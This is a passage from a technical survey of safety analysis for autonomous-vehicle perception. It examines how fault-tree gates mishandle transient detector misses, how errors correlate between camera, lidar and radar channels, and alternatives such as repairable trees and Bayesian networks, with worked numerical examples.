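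For fault trees, the more serious gap is in how to get from a risk limit for the vehicle to targets for its components. Werling and colleagues write that for Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's risk limit down into performance that engineers can verify for each component, but "stays vague on how to accomplish that". The standard also opposes treating functional insufficiencies as equivalent to the faults covered by ISO 26262. An engineer who puts a missed pedestrian and a burnt-out processor under the same OR gate therefore has to justify combining them without much help from either standard.

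A newer specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components directly. Its scope distinguishes insufficient outputs from systematic errors and random hardware errors, and a subclause covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low residual risk. Each project has to make its own safety argument using the document's principles.

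ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard and risk analysis to the other standards. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to derive the AI component's error rates from the vehicle's risk limit, but those two standards don't explain how to do this for a Level 3 car.

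## Do the gates still work when failures come and go?

Even when developers can reliably estimate the rate of a perception error, the gates above it in the fault tree model each failure as permanent. A small example shows how much this can distort the result.

### A monitor with short blind spells

Buerkle and colleagues designed a monitor that compares a car's list of objects with lidar measurements and checks whether each object's reported motion is physically possible. Suppose that a monitor of this kind can stop the car when the main detector misses a pedestrian, but that spray from other vehicles sometimes blinds it. Blind spells begin about once an hour and last 36 seconds on average. The detector makes a hazardous miss, one long enough to cause a collision unless the monitor steps in, at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. (These figures are invented, and the misses have nothing to do with the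 spray.)

The monitor is blind about 1% of the time. Over ten hours, the detector makes a hazardous miss with probability 10⁻³, so the chance of a miss occurring while the monitor is blind is about 10⁻⁵.

An engineer might model this hazard as PAND (monitor blind, hazardous miss). The formula derived earlier then gives 9 × 10⁻⁴, which is about 90 times too high. The monitor first goes blind after an hour on average, and in the model it never recovers, so the car drives the other nine hours without a monitor.

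| Model | Probability of harm in 10 hours |
|---|---|
| Blind spells that end | 0.0000099 |
| PAND (monitor blind, miss) | 0.00090 |
| AND (monitor blind, miss), both permanent | 0.0010 |
| No monitor at all | 0.0010 |
| AND, with a fixed probability of 0.0099 that the monitor is blind | 0.0000099 |

With the PAND gate, the monitor appears to prevent only a tenth of the harm, when it really prevents 99%. The plain static gate in the last row gives the right answer because it uses the share of time that the monitor is blind instead of the time of its first blind spell. This works only if the blind spells and the misses are independent.

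Reversing the inputs can instead make the gate understate the risk. Suppose the monitor has detected a missed pedestrian and is braking, but goes blind before the miss ends and releases the brakes. The gate for this order is PAND (miss, monitor blind). If the first blind spell comes while the detector is working, the gate becomes fail-safe and can no longer fail, so the model includes no risk from then on. This usually happens within the first few hours, so the gate's failure probability never exceeds 10⁻⁴, however long the car drives. If a miss lasts 3.6 seconds on average, a blind spell begins during about one miss in a thousand, and the true probability over 10,000 hours is about 10⁻³, ten times the gate's figure. Over ten hours, the gate overstates the risk a hundredfold, because a miss that ended hours ago still counts when the monitor next goes blind.

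Order can matter for a real monitor, though. If an object's reported speed suddenly becomes wrong, Buerkle and colleagues' monitor can catch the error from the impossible acceleration alone. Once the wrong speed is steady, the implied acceleration is zero, and the monitor has to rely on a mismatch between the predicted and measured positions. A monitor that is blind when the error begins may therefore miss it even after recovering. But only the order within that encounter matters, whereas a PAND gate compares when the monitor first went blind and when the first error occurred over the whole period.

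### Duration and overlap

Take two channels, a camera and a radar, and suppose that the car hits a pedestrian only if both miss her together for at least one second. The table gives four possible encounters, with times in seconds:

| Camera misses her | Radar misses her | Both together | Collision? | PAND (camera, radar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 1.0 to 2.0 | never | no | fails |
| 0 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 s | yes | fails |
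| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 2.0 | 1.5 s | yes | fail-safe |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 to 2.0 | 0.3 s | no | fail-safe |

The gate is right in the second and fourth encounters and wrong in the other two. An AND gate over permanent failures would fail in all four. How long each miss lasts and how much the misses overlap decide the outcome, but neither gate uses these quantities.

Models without any gates can have the same problem. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate the time between collisions by multiplying a rate of perception errors by the share of driving time in which an error would be dangerous. They treat every frame as a new situation, but acknowledge that in 1,000 frames, one 500-frame miss and 100 five-frame misses give the same error rate of 0.5, although the two cases differ greatly in practice.

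Their own data show how much depends on this. In 1.4 hours of recordings, a lidar detector made three misses that could have caused a severe collision, lasting 17 frames in total. At five frames a second, that is just over a second each. Counting the frames gives about 12 errors per hour, and a collision every 0.4 hours. Counting the three misses as three events would raise the time between collisions to about 2.4 hours. (The detector was an academic one, so neither figure describes a real car.)

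How long a miss or a false detection can safely last depends on the traffic. A car travelling at 40 km/h, 30 metres behind a stopped car, has to brake at about 2 m/s² to avoid it. If a miss delays the braking by one second, the car needs 3.3 m/s², and after two seconds it needs 7.9 m/s², close to the limit of hard braking. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates misses by the peak deceleration they require and persistent false detections by the unnecessary braking they cause. Oboril and colleagues calculate that on a motorway at 130 km/h, one second of emergency braking for a phantom object causes a severe rear-end collision only if the next car is less than 20 metres behind.

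The effects of the simulated attacks in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* also depended on the traffic. Collisions were less frequent in stop-and-go driving than on the motorway, but the car came within a metre of the one ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without an attack.

A detector can also recover soon enough to count as recovered in the statistics but too late to prevent a collision. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a simulated collision in which the driving program Apollo detected a pedestrian only intermittently until about half a second before impact, and another in which it never detected a deer. Modeling the missed deer as a permanent failure works quite well until the encounter ends, but a permanent failure can't distinguish between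 detecting a pedestrian half a second before impact and detecting one three seconds before.

### A backup that never hands back control

Suppose the main channel loses an object for one second about once every ten hours, and a cold backup channel takes over for each lapse and then returns control. In 10,000 hours there are about 1,000 lapses, so the backup drives for about 17 minutes in total. If its hardware fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in use, the probability that it breaks in that time is only about 3 × 10⁻⁶. A spare gate never returns control to the main channel, so in the model the backup drives for about 9,990 hours after the first lapse, and the gate fails with probability 0.095.

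Some designs require the car to pull over on the backup channel and not return control to the main channel. A spare gate describes the rest of that trip correctly. But the next trip starts on the main channel again, so the analyst needs a separate calculation for each trip.

A spare gate also switches to the backup the moment the main channel fails, which assumes that something detects the failure. The main path in Ghadhab and colleagues' work reports its hardware failures, but a missed pedestrian usually triggers no such report. The real car then stays on the main channel while the modeled car is already safe on its backup, so the spare gate understates the risk in this respect.

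A monitor could supply the missing signal, but it could also raise false alarms. Salvi and colleagues compared five monitors for a camera-based detector. A neural network caught the largest share of the detector's hazardous misses of a car ahead, roughly five in six, but it also raised false alarms on 77% of the images. Their own monitor raised false alarms on only 3% but caught none of the hazardous misses. At ten frames a second, even 3% would mean a false alarm about every three seconds if frames were independent. A car that switched permanently to its backup at the first alarm, as a spare gate does, would lose its main channel soon after setting off.

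### Fault trees with repair

*Repairable fault trees* allow failed parts to recover. Junges and colleagues left repair out of their unified definition because its meaning is more complicated, but *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* gives precise rules for it. Each basic event has one probability distribution for the time until it fails and another for the time its repair takes. A *repair box* repairs failed parts one at a time and selects which comes next.

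For perception, "repair" means that the glare passes or the pedestrian steps into better light. A blinded monitor and a failing detector don't have to wait for each other to recover, so each needs its own repair box. An FDEP also works differently in these trees. Its dependent events become unavailable when the trigger fails and available again when the trigger recovers, so a single glare event could disable two detectors for a few minutes and then restore both.

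Once parts can recover, the PAND gate needs extra rules. In this semantics, if the right-hand input fails first, the gate becomes fail-safe and returns to normal when that input recovers. A gate that has failed recovers when its right-hand input does, but stays failed if only the left-hand input recovers. Under these rules, PAND (monitor blind, miss) gives the right answer for the example above, about 10⁻⁵. A blind spell that ends without a miss has no lasting effect on the gate, and a miss that the monitor catches blocks the gate only until the miss ends.

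The rule for a gate that has already failed is harder to justify for a car. If the monitor recovers while the detector is still missing the pedestrian, it may be able to stop the car, yet the gate stays failed until the miss ends. This affects how long the gate stays failed, though not the probability that it ever fails, and therefore affects any gate above it that depends on failures overlapping in time.

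In a repairable tree, a spare gate releases its spare as soon as the main part recovers, so control returns to the main part. If several gates are waiting for the same spare, a sharing policy assigns it, for example by fixed priority. The gate switches back even when the recovery is brief, so a flickering detector would make the model switch back and forth every few frames.

Repeated switching also affects how the spare ages. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* draws a new time to failure whenever a gate activates a spare, which the paper calls a simplification. This makes no difference if the spare has a constant failure rate, but a spare that wears out is treated as new at every activation. In the example with 1,000 lapses, that would happen 1,000 times.

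### Can a fixed deadline be expressed?

Repairable trees can come very close to a fixed duration. *A compositional semantics* requires lifetimes and repair times to follow continuous distributions, which excludes a duration of exactly 1.4 seconds but allows one spread evenly between 1.39 and 1.41 seconds. It does so because two exact countdowns of the same length that started together would also end together, and the result could then depend on which one the program processed first. In a Markov chain, by contrast, a countdown with a standard deviation of 1% of its mean needs about 10,000 stages.

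With such a distribution, an engineer could turn a spare gate into a timer. The gate's main input is the miss, and its spare is an artificial part that should practically never fail while idle. Once in use, the spare lasts as long as the car can manage without seeing the pedestrian, say 1.4 seconds. Each miss activates the spare. If the detector recovers before the spare fails, the gate releases the spare, and the next miss starts a new countdown. Otherwise, the gate fails. If misses are memoryless and last one second on average, about a quarter of them last long enough to make the gate fail.

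The trick doesn't work for two channels that must both miss the pedestrian for 1.4 seconds, because in this semantics the main input of a spare gate has to be a single basic event, not an AND gate over the two channels. Spares must also be single parts, so a whole backup channel with its own sensors and computer can't be one. The rules also forbid a main part or a spare from depending on an FDEP, so the model can't include a glare event that disables both.

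These trees also usually need simulation. A plain simulation of the blind monitor needs about 38 million ten-hour trips to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within 10% with 95% confidence. *Rare Event Simulation* reduces the work by *importance splitting*, which makes several copies of any run that has come closer to system failure and gives each copy less weight. This helps most when a failure builds up through several steps.

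### Treating a whole episode as one event

The assumption that failures are permanent is sound for a burnt-out processor. It can also be right for perception if the basic event is a whole hazardous episode, such as "the detector misses a pedestrian for so long that the car can no longer stop". The model doesn't need to include an end to such an event, because the harm is done the first time it happens.

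Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, define an episode of this kind precisely. Their *hazardous misperception pattern* combines a driving scenario with the sequences of frame errors that would cause a crash in it. In one of their examples, a car is waiting to turn left, and the detector misses or misplaces an oncoming vehicle over several frames, so that the car starts its turn too early. The probability of a crash from this pattern has three factors:

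$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{scenario, pattern})\;\times\;P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{scenario})\;\times\;P(\text{scenario})$$

Engineers can estimate the first factor by inserting error sequences from the pattern into simulated drives and counting the crashes. If every sequence leads to a crash, the factor is one. The third factor is how often the scenario occurs. Only the second factor depends strongly on the detector.

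*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) also treats a short oversight as one event. In one set of experiments, perception has a 10⁻⁴ probability of overlooking any kind of hazard when it arises. The oversight then leads to an accident with a separate probability that depends on the kind of hazard.

For the blind monitor, the episode is a hazardous miss during a blind spell. Its rate is 10⁻⁴ × 0.0099 per hour, or about 990 FIT. The tree can then reserve its dynamic gates for permanent failures. Suppose the monitor's hardware also breaks for good at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour:

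```
Harm from a missed pedestrian              [OR]
├── Hazardous miss during a blind spell    (990 FIT)
└── Hazardous miss with a broken monitor   [AND, with SEQ: monitor, then miss]
    ├── Monitor breaks for good            (10,000 FIT)
    └── First hazardous miss after that    (100,000 FIT)
```

Over 10,000 hours, the blind spells contribute a probability of about 0.010 and the broken monitor about 0.035. As in the BMW hardware trees, replacing the sequence enforcer with a PAND gate would underestimate the broken monitor's contribution, giving 0.026.

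The drawback of this solution is that most of the timing is no longer in the tree. The 990 FIT rate already includes the effect of how long the blind spells last, and no basic event represents a blind spell. An engineer who wants to know what a faster lens cleaner would achieve therefore has to calculate a new rate outside the tree. That calculation also has to include the tracker's rule for dropping an object, the braking distance and the overlap between channels.

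Salay and colleagues say the link between single frames and sequences can also change with the conditions. They argue that errors in successive frames can be independent when rain makes the detector misplace an oncoming car, but not when the car's reflective paint causes the errors, because the paint is the same in every frame. The calculation outside the tree therefore has to treat each condition separately.

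The definition of the episode also has to include every dangerous sequence of errors. Salay and colleagues treat this as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and suggest fault trees as one way to support it. A definition based only on missed frames would have left out the Tempe crash, in which the system detected the pedestrian but kept changing its classification of her.

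## Does a standby channel help when the scene causes the failure?

A standby channel helps only if it works when the main channel fails. Fault tree calculations largely assume that it will, because they multiply the probabilities of basic events that the engineer hasn't linked. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), for example, describes a program that treats faults as independent unless they belong to a common cause that the engineer has defined. This default is sensible for two processors with separate power supplies, but less so for two detectors on the same car, because they sense the same road and a scene that makes the main detector fail may well make the standby fail too.

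### From correlation to joint errors

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) work out the correction in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test…* Suppose that each channel errs with probability p, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the channels always err together. Then

$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the product of the two channels' error probabilities, and the second is the covariance of their errors. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.6, the joint error probability is about 0.006, which is 60 times the independent value of 0.0001. Dividing the joint probability by p gives a 0.604 probability that the standby errs when the main channel has just erred. The standby therefore compensates for about 40% of the main channel's errors, compared with 99% under the tree's independence assumption.

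For small p, the joint error is roughly ρp. Cutting each channel's error rate tenfold therefore cuts the joint error only tenfold, whereas it would cut it a hundredfold if the channels were independent.

Ghadhab and colleagues assume that nothing else fails during a transient fault. This is reasonable for independent hardware faults, but in the example above, the second error occurs more than half the time when the first does.

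### Fog is enough

Channels can be dependent even if they share no parts or software. Suppose 1% of hours are foggy, and each of two channels fails with probability 10⁻⁴ in a clear hour and 10⁻² in a foggy one. Suppose also that the channels fail independently in any given weather.

| | Clear hour | Foggy hour | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| One particular channel fails | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
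| Both fail | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

An analyst who averages over the weather before multiplying gets (2 × 10⁻⁴)², or 4 × 10⁻⁸. Conditioning on the weather gives 10⁻⁶, which is 25 times higher. Foggy hours account for 99% of that figure.

When the main channel fails, fog is much more likely than usual. Only 1% of all hours are foggy, but half of the hours in which the main channel fails are. The standby therefore has to take over in much worse conditions than it meets on average. It still helps a great deal, since both channels fail together about 200 times less often than one channel does. The tree with averaged probabilities leaves out this effect of fog and gives a factor of 5,000.

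Treating the channels as independent in this example would underestimate the probability that both fail by a factor of 25, even though the correlation between their failures is only 0.005.

*Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) states that when fault trees share components, the remaining failures are independent once the analyst has fixed the state of every shared source, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The same applies to weather, but only if the analyst has found every shared source. If thick fog impairs both channels more than thin fog does, their failures remain correlated within the foggy hours, and 10⁻⁶ is also too low.

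### Can developers train networks to fail differently?

The obvious remedy is to build the second channel differently. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this with small image classifiers, which are much simpler than a car's perception system but easy to train repeatedly. They used two datasets: EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They varied whether the two networks in each pair shared training data, architecture and the method for setting initial parameters, and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

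| | Letters (EMNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR10) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, same training data | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Correlation, separate training data | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Average accuracy, same training data | 91% | 72% |
| Average accuracy, separate training data | 90% | 66% |

Changing the architecture or the initial parameters made almost no difference. Separate training data lowered the correlation, but the networks also became less accurate. Combining both effects in the formula for joint errors gives no net benefit. On the letters, both networks are wrong on about 6.5% of images with or without separate training data. On the photographs, separate data raises the joint error from about 22% to 26%.

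Some of the correlation could come from images that are hard for both networks, as fog is for both channels. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were about them. Among the most uncertain images, the correlation fell to about 0.25 for networks with separate training data, but statistical tests still rejected independence. Among the images on which the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. A monitor that relies on the networks' own uncertainty would be of little use for those errors.

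They also tried to train the networks to make different errors, by adding a penalty whenever one network leaned towards the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty reduced the correlation on the letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A severe penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Another penalty, applied directly to the correlation, made it negative but improved combined accuracy less than the first penalty did.

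Adding more networks also helped less than hoped. When five networks were trained on the letters in the ordinary way, all five were wrong on about 4% of images. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 2.5 images in a million.

Giving the networks different views of the same object lowered the correlation more. The researchers rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits and gave each of five networks a flat picture from a different angle, as a crude stand-in for five sensors. The average correlation dropped to about 0.25, and the penalties did not lower it further. All five networks failed together on about 3% of the digits, whereas multiplying their individual error rates would give 0.09%.

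Gottschalk and colleagues warn that these results don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another far more than two pictures of a digit do.

### Camera and lidar on real roads

Later measurements come closer to a real car. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same recorded drives. For each of 187,544 labelled objects in the nuScenes validation data, they noted which of the two had found it. They don't report a correlation, but it follows from their counts:

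| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Distance, like fog, makes detection harder for both sensors at once, because a faraway pedestrian fills few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. Both detectors missed distant pedestrians with few laser returns in 82% of cases. But distance doesn't fully explain the correlation between the detectors' errors, which remains within each distance band.

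The sensors complement each other. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones, but this was true of only 2.9% of trucks, whose large surfaces return plenty of laser light. Adding the lidar detector to the camera detector reduced the share of missed objects from 53.6% to 31.2%, but a fault tree that multiplied the two miss rates would predict 21.3%.

The miss rates are so high because they count every labelled object, however distant or irrelevant to the car's path, so they are a poor measure of how often the car is in danger. They also describe single frames, so they don't show how long both detectors miss the same object. Cao and colleagues did not include radar, and they left out weather and lighting because a label for a whole scene can't explain why the camera found one pedestrian in the rain and missed the next. This dataset therefore can't test the condition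 in the fog example.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares two cheaper forms of redundancy in the driving simulator CARLA. A single detector made errors on 19.4% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. When a second camera 30 centimetres to the side fed the same network, both channels made errors on 15.5% of objects. When a second network of a different design processed the original image, both made errors on 9.6%. If the two channels in each pair err about equally often, these figures imply error correlations of roughly 0.75 for the two cameras and 0.4 for the two networks.

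This seems to contradict the finding that architecture hardly matters, but the networks in the earlier experiment differed by one layer, while these belong to different families of detector. Two detectors from the same family, YOLO, shared almost as many errors as the two cameras did. The measure also somewhat overstates the benefit of diversity, because it counts a false detection by one network as an error the other avoided, even though the car must still determine which network is right. Combining the outputs of the two cameras lowered the detection score from 0.522 to 0.436 at best, while adding the second network raised it to 0.580.

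### The case for different kinds of sensor

Sensor physics gives a better reason than training to expect channels to fail independently. Low sun blinds a camera but not a radar, which emits its own signal. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as largely immune to poor light and resilient to bad weather, whereas fog weakens and scatters lidar's laser pulses. Reflections can create ghost objects in radar data, but cameras don't share this weakness.

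Suppose that the standby in the fog example is a radar channel that fails with probability 10⁻⁴ per hour in any weather. The probability that both channels fail then drops from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is exactly the product of the two channels' average failure probabilities. A shared condition creates no dependence between channels if it affects only one of them. Channels with opposite weaknesses can fail together slightly less often than independent ones. Suppose that glare impairs one channel and fog the other, that each condition is present in 1% of hours, and that the two never coincide. The joint failure probability is then 3 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁸ for independent channels.

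Weast (2020), of Intel, bases a safety argument on this idea in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*. The car has one channel that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone, instead of merging all sensors into one picture. Mud on a lens or a metal plate in the road disables one channel at most. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, uses separate camera and radar-lidar subsystems, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), whereas Tesla relies on cameras alone.

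Weast's goal is at least 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures, which no fleet could demonstrate directly. But if each channel goes 10,000 hours between such failures, multiplying the two figures gives 100 million hours, and 100 test cars could verify each channel's figure within a few months.

The multiplication requires almost perfect independence. If 10,000 hours means a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the 100 million hours to 1 million, and a correlation of 0.4 reduces them to 25,000. The 0.4 for camera and lidar in nuScenes is only a rough guide, because it refers to single objects rather than dangerous hours. To reach 10 million hours, the correlation has to stay below about 0.0009.

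Testing each channel separately can't show that a standby channel helps when the scene causes the failure. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation between the channels' failures takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because the evidence consists of joint failures, the rare events that separate testing was meant to avoid having to count. Separate channels are still safer, as Weast argues, than a single merged channel that can't cope without one of its sensors.

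Some common causes of failure also remain when a car uses different types of sensors. A parked van, for example, can hide a child from all of them. Possenti and colleagues list faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar alike, such as vibration that shifts the sensors relative to each other, or a timing error that makes their data refer to different moments. They also list combined faults, such as misalignment in fog, which disrupts the matching of camera and lidar data.

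One sensor rarely duplicates another. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, describe the information from different sensors as overlapping but not equivalent. They combine the sensors' contributions with the formula 1 − ∏(1 − q), which has the same form as the OR rule for independent events. But they state that it is not a probability model and that correlated degradation needs separate treatment.

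### Fog as a trigger in a dynamic fault tree

Fault trees usually represent a common cause as one extra basic event that disables both channels, as in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), a comparison of methods for industrial safety systems. A functional dependency does the same in a dynamic tree. Fog, however, doesn't always disable a channel. In the example it does so in one foggy hour out of a hundred, so a probabilistic dependency (PDEP) fits better:

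```
Both channels fail               [AND]
├── Main channel fails
└── Standby channel fails

Fog ──PDEP, p = 0.01──> Main channel fails
Fog ──PDEP, p = 0.01──> Standby channel fails
```

The engineer has to draw a separate dependency for each channel here. As Junges and colleagues define it, a single PDEP with two dependent events would disable either both channels or neither, so the probability of losing both in a foggy hour would be 10⁻² instead of 10⁻⁴.

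Real channels probably lie between these extremes, which a tree can also represent. If tests showed that both channels fail in 0.3% of foggy hours, the engineer could use a shared PDEP with p = 0.003 and a separate one for each channel with p = 0.007. Each channel would still fail in about 1% of foggy hours. But the 0.3% has to come from recordings of both channels in the same fog, because the engineer can't derive it from the tree. The frequency of fog has to be measured too.

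Recurring fog is a bigger problem for the tree. Suppose fog arrives about once every 100 hours and lasts an hour. In 10,000 hours the car meets about 100 foggy hours, and the probability that both channels fail together in at least one of them is about 0.01. In the tree, fog is a basic event that can occur only once, so the dependencies can trigger failures only in the first foggy hour. The tree therefore gives a probability of 10⁻⁴ and leaves out the other 99 hours.

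The channels' own failures distort the result in the opposite direction. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, each channel has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 clear hours. Channels in the tree never recover after failing, so a lapse in one channel in March and a lapse in the other in October count as a joint failure. This raises the AND gate's probability to 0.40, while the true figure, including fog, is still about 0.01.

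Shortening the period to one hour removes both errors. Fog becomes an event with a fixed probability of 0.01, the tree gives about 10⁻⁶ for each hour, and 10,000 such hours add up to the correct 0.01. But every hour then starts with both channels working, so the tree cannot represent a processor that burned out the week before.

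## Which other models can represent these failures?

A model that handles both recurring fog and a permanently broken processor would need error rates that depend on the scene, channels that can recover, outcomes that depend on how long a miss lasts, and a way for one cause to impair several channels. It would also need data that a developer can collect, and only some of the proposals so far have used a real detector.

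### Fault trees with new elements

A component fault tree splits a fault tree into one small tree per component, with failures passing between components through ports. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* adds deficiencies and mitigation measures to these trees. A *deficiency* merges a functional insufficiency and its triggering condition into one event, such as "the detector misses pedestrians against low sun". Zeller's *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees* describes the aim as a single model of failures and weaknesses that also documents how engineers have mitigated each risk.

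Zeller, who works at Siemens, applied the method to a small rover that brakes automatically. Ultrasonic sensors measure distance, a YOLO network finds pedestrians in the camera images, and a fusion component combines the two. The hazards are a collision and an unintended stop. The minimal cut sets show which combinations of faults and deficiencies lead to a hazard, and so where a mitigation is missing. The analysis needs only expert knowledge, but it produces no probabilities. In 2023 Zeller listed quantifying deficiencies as an open problem and suggested Bayesian networks for it.

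Zeller also concedes that separate elements for the weakness and the condition are sometimes better. For example, if two cameras each have their own deficiency event that includes low sun, the cut set has two members and looks like a double failure. If low sun is instead a separate event that feeds both cameras, the engineer can see that it alone is enough to make both fail, because the weaknesses are always present.

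*SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (Herd, Kreutz and Trapp, 2025) attaches numbers to the link between conditions and weaknesses. As in fuzzy fault trees, the numbers are degrees, which suit conditions without a sharp boundary, such as heavy rain. The method identifies the causal paths where an intervention would help most, and the paper demonstrates it on a running example. The degrees are better for ranking causes than for checking a failure-rate limit in FIT.

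### Joining a fault tree to a model of dependent events

The Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2) keeps the ordinary fault tree and models only the dependent events separately. *Modelling complexity in system safety*, which generalises the method, calls a set of events that influence each other a *dependency group*. The analyst finds the probability of every combination of states in the group from data, a Petri net or a Markov chain. A binary decision diagram then represents the whole tree. Along each path through the diagram, the program multiplies the probabilities of the independent events by the joint probability for the group.

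The camera and lidar counts from nuScenes would fit this format directly. Both detectors missed 31.2% of objects, only the camera detector missed 22.4%, only the lidar detector missed 8.6%, and both found the remaining 37.8%. An AND gate over the two channels would then give the measured 31.2%.

Parts can also recover. To replace a whole branch of the tree with one repairable event, the analyst calculates the probability Q that the branch is in a failed state and the frequency W with which it enters that state. The failure rate λ and the recovery rate ν are then

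$$\lambda = \frac{W}{1-Q}, \qquad \nu = \frac{W}{Q}$$

For the monitor with short blind spells, Q is 0.0099 and W is 0.99 per hour. These values give one failure per hour of working time and a recovery rate of 100 per hour, which corresponds to the 36-second average spell in the earlier example. A Petri net can also use durations that aren't exponential. But the rest of the tree receives only joint probabilities, so any rule about how long two misses overlap has to be inside the group's own model.

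*Modelling complexity in system safety* handles causes shared by several trees with the conditioning step described earlier. Its printed formula omits the probability of each state, which an analyst has to add. Without it, the formula would give a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour in the fog example, a hundred times the correct 10⁻⁶. The paper has no perception example.

*State/event fault trees* distinguish states, which last, from events, which are instantaneous. A miss can be a state that one event begins and another ends, so recovery and duration are easy to draw. *Empirical Evaluation of State Event Fault Tree and Fault Tree* describes a controlled experiment in which students at TU Kaiserslautern modelled the safety of an assisted-living system. The state/event trees were easier and more effective to use than fault trees combined with Markov chains. The experiment compared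 modelling effort and did not involve a driving system. According to the same report, industry seldom uses these trees.

### Bayesian networks of triggering conditions

In a Bayesian network, each node is a variable with a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A node can have more than two values, so "occlusion" can be none, partial or large. One condition can also affect several sensors. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts draw the arrows from cause to effect and that data supply the tables.

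The direction of the arrows matters when a developer wants to change something. In one of their examples, weather affects both the brightness of objects and the camera detector's miss rate. Their probability tables give these results:

| Brightness of the object | Misses among objects that happen to have it | Misses if every object had it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
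| High | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Bright objects seem easiest to detect only because most of them appear in sunshine, when the detector works better anyway. A developer who relied on the middle column and brightened every image would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

Their main example has two sensors. Object size and occlusion affect one, and traffic density and distance affect the other. Dense traffic also causes occlusion, so it impairs both. Gansch and colleagues compare this network with a fault tree that has independent basic events. In the tree, the second sensor fails only when traffic is dense and the object is far away, so without dense traffic the combined system never fails. In the network, removing dense traffic makes misses only 3.6 times rarer. The network's result is more believable, since sensors also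 miss objects on quiet roads.

The shared cause is weak in this example. Calculated from the network's tables, the probability that both sensors miss an object is 1.93 × 10⁻⁴, only 6% higher than if they were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.0008, compared with 0.4 for the real camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes. One reason is that distance affects only one sensor in the network, whereas it made detection harder for both detectors on the real drives. Gansch and colleagues state that the example data don't come from an actual system, so the network demonstrates the method but isn't evidence of how dependent real sensors are.

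Filling the tables from real drives would take a lot of data. A detector that depends on six conditions with three values each needs 729 miss rates, and the rare combinations are likely to be the dangerous ones. The network also doesn't model time, so it gives the probability of a miss in a given scene but not how long the miss lasts.

### A runtime check feeding a network

A network can also run inside the car. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a platoon of automated vehicles that follow a human driver at a set distance. Each follower has a neural network that reads speed-limit signs. At runtime, SafeML checks whether an image resembles the training images for the class that the neural network chose.

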